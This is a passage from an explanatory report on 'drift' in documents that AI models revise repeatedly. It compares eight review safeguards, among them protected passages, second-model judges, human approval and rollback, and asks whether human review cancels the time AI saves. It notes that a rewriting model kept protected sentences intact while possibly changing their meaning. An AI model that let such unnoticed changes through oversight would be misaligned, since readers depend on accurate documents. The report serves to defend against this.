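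In the year after the change, the number of bad edits that became visible to readers fell by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large compared with the usual month-to-month variation. The system didn't clearly change the quality of the edits people submitted, and newcomers were only slightly less likely to return.

The delays depended on how many people could review. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers, and the median edit by an unregistered user waited two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400, and the median wait was more than 13 days.

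This is good evidence for approval as a defence against vandalism, but it doesn't show that approval prevents drift. Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad if somebody reverted it, so a dropped hedge that a reviewer approved would count as a good edit. Each approved version also replaces the one before it as the standard, which means that a series of acceptable small changes can still move the article a long way. And an experienced editor who pastes in a model's rewrite would usually bypass the queue. (The study covers a period before people commonly edited with language models.)

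### Eight practices compared

| Practice | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Altered words and figures that a large rewrite would hide | Small changes that add up | More separate approvals | Good for model judges on single edits; older studies of code |
| Comparison with an approved baseline | Accumulated changes, including deletions | Errors in the baseline; stale facts | A full check at intervals, and upkeep of the baseline | Inference |
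| Checking citations at the source | Claims that the source doesn't support, even old ones | Deleted or uncited claims; errors in the source | Very high | Good for finding errors in new articles |
| Automated tests | Wrong numbers, names, paths and program behaviour | Hedges, reasons, and anything no test covers | High to set up, low to run | Strong for planted wrong numbers |
| Protected passages | Any change to the protected words | Changes around them that alter their meaning | Low | Weak |
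| Second model | Many changed hedges and quantities, given a checklist | Errors that both models overlook | Under one cent per document | Good for single edits, but mixed |
| Named human approval | Errors that the person looks for and recognises | Omissions; changes approved unread | High | Mixed, mostly from medicine and code |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it removes damage that someone has found | Damage that nobody has noticed | Low at first, higher as good edits follow the bad one | Routine on Wikipedia; inference for drift |

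Checking citations, like running automated tests, compares the document with something other than its own earlier versions, so it can find errors that were already in the baseline. But it is slow. Checking 178 suspicious articles took about half of Wiki Education's staff a month.

Protected passages are less safe than they look. The rewriting model in Kaliutau's test kept all 80 protected sentences word for word, but a check of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. The meaning of a protected sentence can also change when the text around it changes. If someone had protected the sensor sentence after its third version, moving it away from the heading "Low supply voltage" would still have made it wrong.

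Naming the person who approves a change could encourage more careful reading, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Naming the approver does at least tell later editors whom to ask.

Rollback works best soon after the damage, because restoring an old version also discards the good edits made since, as with Wikipedia's bulk removals. Once good edits have followed, putting a lost exception back by hand is usually better, though it takes some care if later edits depend on the mistake.

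None of the eight practices appears to have been tested by following the same documents through many AI revisions and measuring the distortion that remained. Approval before publication comes closest because it was studied over a year of real edits in 17 editions, but people wrote those edits and nobody measured drift. Small changes, checklists for model judges and automatic recalculation have been tested directly, mostly on single edits or short sessions. The case for baseline comparison, repeated source checks and rollback is inferred from how drift works. Lam and colleagues also recommend checking each update for contradictions before saving it, but they did not test this in an experiment.

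### Whether review cancels the time saved

If a person has to check everything a model writes, the model may save no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports research suggesting that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a different study, in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. It warns that reviewing and editing might offset the gain.

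Companies can keep the time AI saves them if they review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer. The company did so within ten months, and the number of changes per reviewer also doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent.

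The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which supports lighter review. But reversals reveal only faults that someone noticed, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden harm to quality. Code also has tests and users who complain when it fails, whereas nobody may notice that a manual has lost an exception until somebody needs that exception.

Whether using a model to revise a document saves time depends on how much each revision changes. Suppose checking one claim in the 200-claim specification takes half a minute. A full check then takes 100 minutes, or an average of 20 minutes per revision if reviewers do it every five revisions. If each revision changes only ten claims, reviewing those changes adds 5 minutes, so the model has to save more than 25 minutes per revision to be worthwhile. If the model rewrites the whole specification each time, reviewers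 spend 120 minutes per revision, and writing the change by hand will often be quicker.

This estimate overstates the review time that using a model adds, because human edits need review too. It also assumes that all claims need the same checking. If 40 of the 200 concern safety limits or contractual duties, reviewers could check only those against the baseline every five revisions, which would reduce the total to 9 minutes per revision. They would check the other 160 during occasional full reviews, and a note on the first page could give the date of the last one.
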